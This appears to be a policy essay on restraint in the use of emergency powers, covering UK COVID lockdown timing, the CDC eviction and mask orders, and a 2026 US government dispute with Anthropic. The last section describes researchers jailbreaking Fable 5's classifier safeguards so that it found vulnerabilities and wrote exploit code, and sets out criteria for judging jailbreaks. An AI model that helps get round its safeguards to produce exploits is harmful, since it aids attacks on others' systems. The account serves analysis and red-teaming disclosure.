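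The best British figures come from *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022), which followed about 50,000 adults from April 2020 to February 2021. About 15 percent became noticeably less compliant. Most of the others reported similar compliance in the first and second waves. The participants were volunteers who described their own behavior, so the true decline may have been larger.

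Fatigue was therefore real for some people and some behaviors, as it was for Ukrainians who heard air-raid alerts for months. Whitty was right that distancing would be difficult to sustain. But the decline was partial and took months, while the decision in March was about whether to start a week or two earlier. If, for illustration, distancing had weakened steadily by a fifth over forty weeks, starting one week earlier would have made it only half a percentage point weaker on any later date. That is a small loss compared with the benefit of slowing an epidemic that was doubling every few days.

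Even this may overstate the role of fatigue. Governments relaxed their rules in the summer of 2020, and people who met friends because the rules now allowed it were not showing fatigue. The Inquiry also found that confusion between advice and law undermined compliance, and that reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules damaged public confidence. Starting restrictions earlier in March would not have made any of these problems worse.

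These studies make it hard to believe that people would have stopped complying with an earlier lockdown before the peak. They can't show how people would have behaved, though, because no part of England had an earlier lockdown.

### How waiting can use up compliance

The British government feared that people would tire of restrictions, not that it would lose its legal powers. It imposed the lockdown under existing public health law, and neither Whitty's warning nor SAGE's advice concerned what Parliament might do later. In this case, *D* in the earlier calculation comes entirely from compliance. Tired people usually still comply to some extent, whereas a repeal can leave officials with no power at all.

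Compliance also depends on how long restrictions last, and a late start can make them last longer. SAGE estimated on March 23 that cases were doubling every three to four days. At three and a half days, a week's delay allows two doublings, so four times as many people are infected when restrictions begin. Infections usually fall more slowly than they rose. If restrictions halve them every two weeks, it takes

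2 halvings × 2 weeks = 4 weeks

to get back to where they were before the delay. If officials lift restrictions only once infections reach a certain level, waiting a week saves one week of restrictions at the start but moves the end back by five weeks, the week of waiting plus the four weeks of decline. People then have to comply for four weeks longer in total.

The two-week figure is an assumption, but waiting lengthens restrictions at any rate of decline, because infections have further to fall after a late start. This does not hold if officials end restrictions on a fixed date or, as the British government did until mid-March, plan to let the epidemic run its course.

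Waiting can also make the restrictions harsher. Early in an epidemic, officials can try milder measures and see whether people's contacts fall. By March 23 they had no time for that, because London's intensive care units were on course to fill within ten days. Hallett's suggestion that earlier measures might have made the lockdown unnecessary is speculative, and the executive summary says only that this was conceivable. Earlier measures would much more likely have made the lockdown shorter.

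England delayed restrictions again in autumn 2020, though not necessarily for fear of fatigue. The Inquiry found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened England's second lockdown, which began on November 5, or perhaps prevented it. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

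### What officials could have known in early March

The best defense of the officials is that they followed the main body of scientific advice when the data were very poor. In a closing statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the chief medical officer's office says that Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed about timing and passed on SAGE's central view. SAGE had also advised the government on March 5 to plan for behavioral and social measures.

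They also had good reasons for caution. Long restrictions would seriously harm children, isolated people and workers who could not do their jobs from home. A vaccine might have taken years, and a government that locked down in March had no obvious way to end the lockdown. Hallett acknowledges that ministers often had no right answer. When the estimates of infections changed, the advisers changed their minds within days.

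But some of the people closest to the data were already alarmed. Medley told the Inquiry it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. On March 10, Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to a Downing Street adviser because he was very keen for Johnson to see it, according to a transcript from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

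The poor data also do not fully excuse the delay, because uncertainty about the number of cases was a reason to act sooner. Officials knew they were testing too few people, so they knew the count was too low, though not by how much. When infections may be doubling twice a week, acting a week too early adds about a week of restrictions, while acting a week too late can lead to several more weeks of restrictions and many deaths.

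This defense justifies the fear of a second peak much better than the fear of fatigue. Epidemiologists had sound reasons to expect infections to return after a lockdown, but the government's behavioral scientists had not told it that people would soon stop complying. In the email about going too early, Whitty also wrote that there was "no doubt" China's restrictions had a major effect. If he doubted that British people would keep following such measures, the government could have started with milder ones in early March and measured how people responded.

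## The US Centers for Disease Control in 2021 and 2022: one power pressed and one defended

Unlike British officials, who worried about losing the public's patience, American health officials had more reason to worry about judges. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based two disputed pandemic orders on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. One order stopped landlords from evicting tenants, and the other made travelers wear masks. In August 2021 officials renewed the eviction ban although they doubted it would survive in court. In April 2022 they appealed a ruling against the mask order, largely to protect the CDC's authority, but did not try to restore the order during the appeal.

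The clause's first sentence lets health officials make the rules they judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states. The second lists what they may provide for, including inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and "other measures". Both disputes were largely about whether the second sentence limits the first. Before the pandemic, officials had used the clause mostly for quarantines and for bans on selling animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

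### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support. It did not renew the ban in July, so in September the CDC imposed its own, which covered rented homes nationwide. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants might move to other states and take the virus with them. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the agency then extended it until the end of July 2021.

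In May 2021 a federal judge in Washington held that the CDC had exceeded its powers, but let the eviction ban continue during the government's appeal. Landlords' groups asked the Supreme Court to end the ban at once, and in June the Court refused by five to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its powers. He let the ban run because it had only a few weeks left, but warned that any extension past July 31 would need "clear and specific congressional authorization" (Howe, 2021, *Divided court leaves eviction ban in place*).

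The White House at first accepted this. On July 29 it announced that it would let the ban expire and asked Congress to extend it, as Fortune's *Biden to allow nationwide ban on evictions expire July 31* (2021) reported, but Congress did not. On August 2 the White House was still insisting that only Congress could act, as an NPR host noted in an interview with the network's White House reporter, Tamara Keith. The next day the CDC issued a new ban, lasting until October 3, in counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus. KQED's *CDC Issues New Eviction Ban for Most of the Country* noted that this could help repair a rift with liberal Democrats.

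President Biden (2021), in *Remarks on the COVID-19 Response and National Vaccination Efforts*, told reporters that most constitutional scholars thought a new eviction ban was "not likely to pass constitutional muster", though a few thought it worth trying. He said the litigation would at least allow time to pay out about $45 billion in rental aid.

The order lasted 23 days. On August 26, the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021), with three justices dissenting. The majority called section 361(a) "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power". It reasoned that the measures listed in the clause act directly on disease, while an eviction spreads the virus between states only if an infected tenant moves to another state. The majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear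 authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. It asked whether the CDC, if it could ban evictions, could also order free grocery deliveries or free internet service.

Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the clause plainly allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also pointed out that Congress had extended the CDC's first ban without objecting to the agency's reading of the law, and criticized the Court for deciding the matter without full briefing or argument.

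The ruling ended the moratorium and left the CDC unable to impose another without a new law. It did not limit quarantines or other measures aimed directly at infection. But the majority read the list in the second sentence as a guide to what the first sentence permits, and this reading could affect every later order under the clause.

### What the extra weeks achieved

State and local governments paid out about $2.5 billion in rental aid in August 2021, with payments from the main fund up $550 million from July, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *August Treasury Data on ERA1 and ERA2 Show Spending Uptick* (2021). The aid reached 459,000 households. The ban kept tenants in their homes while they waited for the money, but the payments did not depend on it. They kept growing after it ended, to nearly $2.8 billion in September, according to the Treasury Department's *More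 than 510,000 Households Received Emergency Rental Assistance in September*. The governments had spent only about a sixth of the aid by the end of August, so 23 days was far too short to distribute it all.

The effect on evictions was probably modest. Haas, Rangel and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis*, estimated that landlords filed at least 1.55 million fewer eviction cases than normal during the year of the moratorium, which is about 30,000 a week, or 100,000 over the 23 extra days. But the moratorium wasn't responsible for all of these. In the 31 cities and six states the researchers tracked, filings were about 49 percent of their historical average before the ruling and peaked at only 63 percent afterward. If the moratorium accounted for just that difference, it was responsible for a little over a quarter of the missing cases, and the extra days prevented or postponed about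 28,000 filings.

This estimate is rough because rental aid was growing quickly in the autumn and may have hidden part of the ban's effect, and because not every filing ends in an eviction. The effect also varied by city. In Houston, filings rose from 52 percent below the historical average to 13 percent below it, while in New York, which had its own protections, they barely changed.

Officials have to weigh these gains against the damage to the CDC's authority. For eviction bans, the damage was small, because five justices had already indicated that they thought the ban unlawful. If officials had saved the power for a worse pandemic, the Court would probably not have let them use it. In the earlier calculation, *D*, the added risk of losing the power, was close to zero.

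For the CDC's other powers, *D* was probably higher. If the ban had expired on July 31, the landlords' case might have ended without a Supreme Court opinion on section 361(a). Kavanaugh's warning did not bind other judges, and the federal appeals courts were split. By issuing an order they expected to lose in court, officials gave the Court an opportunity to write an opinion that judges could apply to masks. The Penn State law professor Daniel Walters thinks one judge did apply it. In The Hill's *Biden appeal of judge's mask mandate ruling risks backfiring*, he said the eviction decision gave district courts a "green light" to gut the statute.

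### Walensky's "break" from masks

By early 2022 the CDC was trying to preserve public cooperation. On February 25 its director, Rochelle Walensky, announced looser guidance on masks and said the agency wanted to give people "a break from things like mask wearing when our levels are low". People could then "reach for them again" if things got worse (CDC (2022)). She had used almost the same words at a White House (2022) briefing nine days earlier.

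Under the new guidance, the agency assigned each county a low, medium or high level based on new COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. It recommended masks for everyone in indoor public places only at the high level, and about 70 percent of Americans lived in counties below that level. A reporter from San Jose pointed out that under the rules in force that morning, nearly all of California should still have been wearing masks.

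Walensky's reasoning resembles Chris Whitty's in England two years earlier, but she had a much better case. Whitty wanted to delay restrictions while infections were growing fast and nobody was immune. Walensky relaxed them after more than 200 million Americans had received a primary course of vaccine, so the harm from holding back was smaller. She also announced in advance the conditions under which masks would return. Without a published threshold to show clearly when the time has come, an official who is saving a measure for later may keep finding reasons to wait.

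Walensky offered no evidence that a break would make people more willing to wear masks later. It might make them less willing, since people can lose the habit and some may take the end of a recommendation as proof that the danger has passed. The guidance was also only advice, while the travel mask order was a legal requirement, and she said the new levels did not apply to it.

### The appeal over travel masks

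The travel order had taken effect on February 1, 2021, after a month in which COVID-19 killed more than 3,000 Americans a day. It covered planes, trains, buses, ships and the places where people board them. By April 2022 the CDC seemed ready to drop it. The agency last extended the order by just 15 days, to May 3, to study a new variant.

On April 18, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Tampa struck down the order nationwide. She held that masks were not "sanitation" because a mask "cleans nothing", and that they did not resemble the other measures listed in section 361(a). She also held that the CDC had not adequately explained the order and should have asked for public comments first. Airlines immediately stopped requiring masks.

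The next day the Justice Department (2022) promised to appeal if the CDC still considered the order necessary. It described the CDC's power to require masks as "an important authority the Department will continue to work to preserve". The CDC said on April 20 that the order was still necessary, and the department filed its appeal. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, April 20, 2022* (2022), Psaki said the administration wanted to preserve the CDC's authority for "current and future public health crises".

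Unnamed officials had told The Japan Times (2022) even more clearly that the top priority was to protect the government's remaining power in case it needed a mandate months later. This is the closest any official in these cases came to the argument for restraint. But an appeal was not the obvious way to protect that power, and some people argued that the government should let the case end.

Appealing was risky because a loss could bind judges in later cases. Mizelle's ruling ended this order everywhere, but it was not a binding precedent, so another judge could have upheld a similar order in the next pandemic. HealthDay's *If CDC Finds Mask Mandate on Planes Still Needed* explained that an appeals court's ruling binds judges in its region. The appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta, which covers much of the Southeast and had seven judges appointed by Republican presidents and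 four by Democrats. The losing side could then appeal to the Supreme Court, which could choose to hear the case, and its ruling would bind every federal court.

A case can also become moot, meaning that the dispute is over and a court can no longer give anyone useful relief. Federal courts may decide only live disputes. If a case becomes moot during an appeal, the appeals court usually vacates, or erases, the lower court's ruling, because the losing side would otherwise be bound by it without a chance to overturn it. Lawyers trace this practice to a 1950 Supreme Court case about Munsingwear, an underwear maker accused of breaking wartime price controls that ended during the appeal.

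| What the government does | What happens to Mizelle's ruling | Effect on a later mask order |
|---|---|---|
| Does not appeal | It stands | Other judges may follow it or ignore it |
| Appeals and wins | The appeals court reverses it | The CDC has a favorable precedent in the Southeast, unless the Supreme Court disagrees |
| Appeals and loses | The appeals court upholds it | The CDC has a precedent against it in the Southeast, or everywhere if the Supreme Court agrees |
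| Appeals, and the case becomes moot | The appeals court normally erases it | There is no precedent from the case either way |

So the government could get the ruling erased only by appealing, and its chances improved the longer the appeal took.

### What the lawyers advised

Michael Dorf of Cornell Law School warned against appealing. He thought Mizelle's ruling was radical but that five Supreme Court justices might agree with it. The government would then have turned a bad ruling that set no precedent into "the law of the land", over a policy it was phasing out anyway. Eric Feldman of the University of Pennsylvania thought the government would probably lose and that a win would not be very useful. He suggested finding out whether another agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, could impose a similar rule.

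Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University took the opposite view. He said that if the CDC could not require a mask to stop a virus from crossing state lines, it "literally has no power to do anything". In Advisory Board's *DOJ is appealing the decision on CDC's public transit mask mandate* (2022), he predicted that when a really frightening virus arrived, the CDC would be "frightened to act, gun-shy, and always looking over its shoulder".

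James Hodge of Arizona State University gave a better reason to seek an actual win. In KFF Health News' *Sweeping, Limited, or No Powers at All*, he said that even an erased ruling could lead other judges to rule the same way, "because the reasoning was never shot down". Erin Fuse Brown of Georgia State University said that many people thought the risk worth taking because Mizelle had already "neutered" the CDC.

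Dorf seems to have been right about the odds, and Gostin about the danger of an agency too timid to act. They disagreed largely about how much harm an unfavorable ruling does before it becomes binding. Dorf thought it would do little because other judges could ignore it. Gostin expected officials to behave as if the power were gone, in which case it matters little whether the ruling is a precedent.

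Ilya Somin, a law professor who objects to broad emergency powers, disliked the mandate but thought Mizelle's definition of sanitation might be too narrow. Under her definition, he pointed out, the CDC could not even ban people from defecating on the floor of a bus, since a ban doesn't clean anything. He thought the strongest argument against the government was that it had skipped public comments, which normally take at least 30 days. If the CDC had lost only on that point, it could still have required masks, but it might have had to wait a month, which is a serious handicap in an epidemic.

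The government did not ask for a stay, which would have suspended Mizelle's ruling and restored the mandate during the appeal. Gostin told The New York Times, in remarks quoted by Reason, that the administration was basically giving up on the mandate and defending a legal principle. Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy that officials who believed masks were saving many lives would have asked for a stay.

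He had a point. The CDC was telling the public that the order was necessary while the Justice Department did not try to restore it, and that can't have helped the agency's credibility. But asking for a stay would also have been risky. The Supreme Court had issued its eviction ruling in a dispute over a stay, after a few weeks and without full argument. By leaving the mandate suspended, the government avoided sending the mask case to the justices by the same fast route.

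### How the appeal ended

In its brief of May 31, 2022, the Justice Department argued that the travel mask order "falls easily within the CDC's statutory authority", according to OPB's *DOJ asks federal appeals court to reverse order lifting travel mask mandate* (2022). The Eleventh Circuit heard arguments on January 17, 2023. A month later, the Justice Department (2023) told the court that the mask order would expire with the COVID-19 public health emergency, which ended on May 11.

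On June 22 a panel of three judges dismissed the case as moot and vacated Mizelle's ruling. Courts make an exception to mootness when a defendant stops doing something just to escape a lawsuit, since the defendant could otherwise start again once the case ended. Wilson (2023), in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States*, found no hint that the government had ended the emergency for that reason, and "not a grain of evidence" that the CDC planned an identical mandate. Wilson also found that the exception for short-lived actions likely to affect the same people again did not apply, noting that people usually compare COVID-19 with the 1918 influenza pandemic, more than a century earlier.

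Courts can erase a ruling in a moot case whether it went for or against the government. Another federal judge in Florida had upheld the mask order and a testing rule for international travelers, and in December 2023 the Eleventh Circuit (2023) found that challenge moot as well. It therefore erased that ruling, as Law360's *11th Circuit Challenge to Expired COVID-19 Air Travel Restrictions Is Moot* (2024) reported. That same month the Supreme Court erased a ruling against President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal employees on the same grounds, according to SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Feds for Medical Freedom*.

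The government was also lucky that the Eleventh Circuit did not rule on the CDC's powers in the almost four months between the hearing and the end of the emergency. A ruling against the agency in that time would have set the precedent that Dorf feared.

An emergency order with a clear end date is more likely to become moot before an appeals court rules on it. That helps officials who want to preserve an authority, but it also lets them use a doubtful power for months without a higher court deciding whether they have it. Judges may be less forgiving if officials appear to time an order's end to avoid a ruling.

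### Did the CDC keep the power?

Formally, the CDC kept its power to require masks on planes, because no binding decision prevents it from doing so. But the Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) concludes that this authority "remains unclear", and that the uncertainty could affect whether or how quickly the federal government acts in a future emergency.

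The power was also of little use while the government defended it. Mizelle's ruling stood for 14 months, through the following winter. The officials who spoke to The Japan Times had wanted to be able to bring masks back if cases surged within months, but the appeal removed the ruling only after the emergency was over.

The Supreme Court's eviction ruling still stands, so a lawyer defending a new mask order would have to argue that masks act on infection much more directly than an eviction ban does. That is a good argument, since a mask blocks the droplets that carry the virus, but the network's lawyers would not predict whether the justices would accept it. Any judge who wanted to rule against the CDC could also use Mizelle's reasoning, as Hodge warned.

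Trust in the CDC fell during the pandemic, so people might also be less willing to comply with a new order. Even before the ruling, only 56 percent of respondents in an Associated Press-NORC poll supported requiring masks on public transit. The network's fact sheet suggests pressure would shift to state and local health departments if the CDC did not act, but many states have since limited those departments' powers.

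Restraint therefore preserved less than the formal result suggests, but it also gave up little. The CDC had been preparing to drop the mask order anyway, and an immediate fight over a stay might have produced a binding ruling against it. Officials could have protected the agency's authority better in August 2021 by letting the eviction ban expire before the Supreme Court wrote an opinion about it. But that would have led to some 28,000 more eviction filings during a surge in infections, and the benefit would have been a better chance of winning a mask case that no court had yet decided.

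## Federal powers used against Anthropic, February to June 2026

The Trump administration was much less cautious with AI than the CDC had been with masks. Between February and June 2026, it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), labeled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and ordered it to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. Because no catastrophe had happened, these actions are closer to the official's choice after the break-in than the financial and health cases are.

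### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude as it saw fit, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not comply. The deadline was 5:01 p.m. that Friday, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic adapt the model to the military's needs.

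It is hard to see how a product could be both too risky for the government to buy and too important for it to do without, so officials seem to have picked the two powers for leverage. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, pointed out that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who would vote on renewing the DPA, objected to the threat. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they warned that turning the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA". Losing that support is the central fear behind the argument for restraint.

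Anthropic did not give in. Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk on February 27 and made this formal in letters dated March 3. He relied on two laws that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and officials had never used the label against an American company, according to Quartz (2026). President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat.

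Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On March 26 a federal court in California suspended the one Hegseth had made under defense procurement law, and the government appealed. The second rests on a 2018 federal purchasing law, and Anthropic challenged it separately in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). Both cases were still pending at the end of June, when the law firm HSF Kramer expected decisions in late summer or fall.

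A judge blocked part of the government's action 23 days after the letters, which fits the pattern of the tariff and student-debt rulings on overstretched powers. But the order is preliminary, so it lasts only while the case continues, and it doesn't change the statute.

### Did Congress narrow the Defense Production Act?

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, tried to stop the Pentagon by amending the DPA's renewal. His amendment would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let them use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported the plan on March 2. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment two days later, 25 to 16 on party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee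 vote*.

The Republicans who opposed the amendment did not defend the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). Warren Davidson said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI, so an amendment on it was "out of place" in a usually bipartisan bill. The committee's chairman, French Hill, worried about "undercutting all government authority" and said the DPA should be for managing scarcity. His point about scarcity counts against the Pentagon, because Claude was not scarce.

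The renewal bill would still narrow the act by limiting Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but Anthropic's dispute was probably not the reason. The text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) already contained this limit and is dated February 25, one day after Hegseth's ultimatum. Liccardo praised the limit in his speech for the amendment and compared it to the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026).

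The limit would do little harm in a worse crisis. A president facing an AI catastrophe would surely declare a national emergency, and could then use Title I as before. The bill would mainly restrict routine use. It would also have slightly hindered Hegseth, because Trump would have had to declare an emergency first. A limit like this barely raises *D*, the added risk that officials lack the power when the worse crisis comes.

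Other parts of the bill would loosen the act. Congress must now pass a law before the government can spend more than $50 million on purchases and similar incentives to fix a shortage, and the bill would drop that requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The committee's unanimous vote for the bill on April 15, seven weeks after the ultimatum, counts against Warren and Kim's prediction, although they had warned about what would happen if Hegseth used the act, and he only threatened to. The bill then stalled, and by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. A proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have added the renewal, with the same emergency condition, to the annual defense bill. The stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026) changed only the act's expiry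 date.

That short extension does not indicate hostility to the act either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in February, before the ultimatum, that a stopgap can give lawmakers more time to work on changes.

Meanwhile the administration has used the DPA more freely. Roll Call reports that Trump gave the energy secretary new authority under the act in March and the interior secretary similar authority in September. In October Vice President Vance announced DPA support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for a Republican Senate candidate. If Democrats do turn against the act, this kind of spending seems a more likely cause than the threat to Anthropic. Some lawmakers also objected when President Biden used the act for clean energy, but Congress kept funding the act.

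### From voluntary review to a shutdown

On June 2 Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, so officials can look for dangerous hacking abilities and other security problems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says lobbying reportedly cut this period from 90 days. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The government had not published the review procedures by the end of June.

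Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who were looking for security flaws to fix. Before the launch, Anthropic had shown Fable 5 to the government and worked with officials to test its safeguards.

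On June 10 Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models after independent testing. By then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House.

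Tense calls followed on June 12. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarizes Politico's account, in which Amodei argued with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, among others. The officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough of a security problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

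Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

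Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, came back first because officials could choose who used it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

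### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department had often used "is informed" letters to control exports of computer chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Using one to control an AI model was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a letter lets Commerce require a license immediately, but only for exports. Under the department's regulations, an export usually means sending an item abroad, but it can also mean releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

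Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce restrict exports for military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied to people from every country, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

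Neither provision makes remote use of a model an export. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let someone run a copy. In 2016 Commerce said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

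The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, recover a program's code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export. But distillation may be a more serious concern than this comparison suggests, since Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories have copied its models' abilities this way.

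Officials could have tried other theories, but each has a problem.

| What the government would control | Whom this would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | People who handle the files, including foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has said that potential access is not a release |
| Particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get those answers | Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not specify any such answers |
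| Services to foreigners, under sanctions law | Foreign users | Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before Lutnick's letter became public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, so members evidently doubted that existing law covered it. The Harvard essay, which analyzes the letter, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

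Four House members, two from each party, also raised questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps the law requires before classifying something as an emerging technology, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

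If the critics are right, the government has clear authority over a model's weights but much weaker authority over people who only use the model. That might not matter in an emergency lasting a few days, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have taken longer to rule. The weaker authority would matter a great deal if the government needed to keep a model offline for months, or if the developer refused to comply.

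### How dangerous was the flaw?

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sacks also said Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the flaw. In his view, Anthropic had always put safety first but was now putting a consumer product ahead of it.

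Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the flaws found were minor, already known and detectable by other public models. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

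Two weeks later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same code to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned that code, so it made the finding sound somewhat milder than it was.

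Anthropic's safeguards use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check each request and block those that look harmful. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this margin unusually wide for Fable. A trick can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, which Anthropic says is what happened with Amazon's technique.

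Anthropic proposed judging such tricks, known as jailbreaks, by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. By these criteria, Amazon's finding looks mixed. If the technique amounted to a plain request to fix some code, it was easy to use and discover. But if a cheaper model gives the same help, the technique adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do, so the other criteria hardly matter.

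Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so people with access to Amazon's report could check its claim. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

The government never published evidence for its view. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

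A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the order applied to foreigners and why it covered Mythos, although Amazon's report was about Fable. But Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access in those discussions, and officials lifted all the controls 18 days later, which fits poorly with a suspicion of espionage.

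On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the flaw is more convincing. The government might have known something it could not reveal, but it had lost much of the trust it needed for people to assume so. Warren had written in March that the supply chain designation "undermines DOD's credibility" in using the same powers for legitimate purposes, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Presses Hegseth on Anthropic Dispute*. In June Hegseth celebrated the export order by writing that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Some observers suspected a vendetta, though Sacks denied any connection. Using one power for leverage in February therefore made it harder for officials to justify using another in June, even though no law had changed.

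### What the shutdown cost and what it achieved

The order took away a tool people were using to defend computer systems. The security experts complained that defenders lost the best models when Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. Mythos 5's trusted partners lost access for at least two weeks. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said researchers were studying the model and hospitals were piloting it when a foreign government switched it off.

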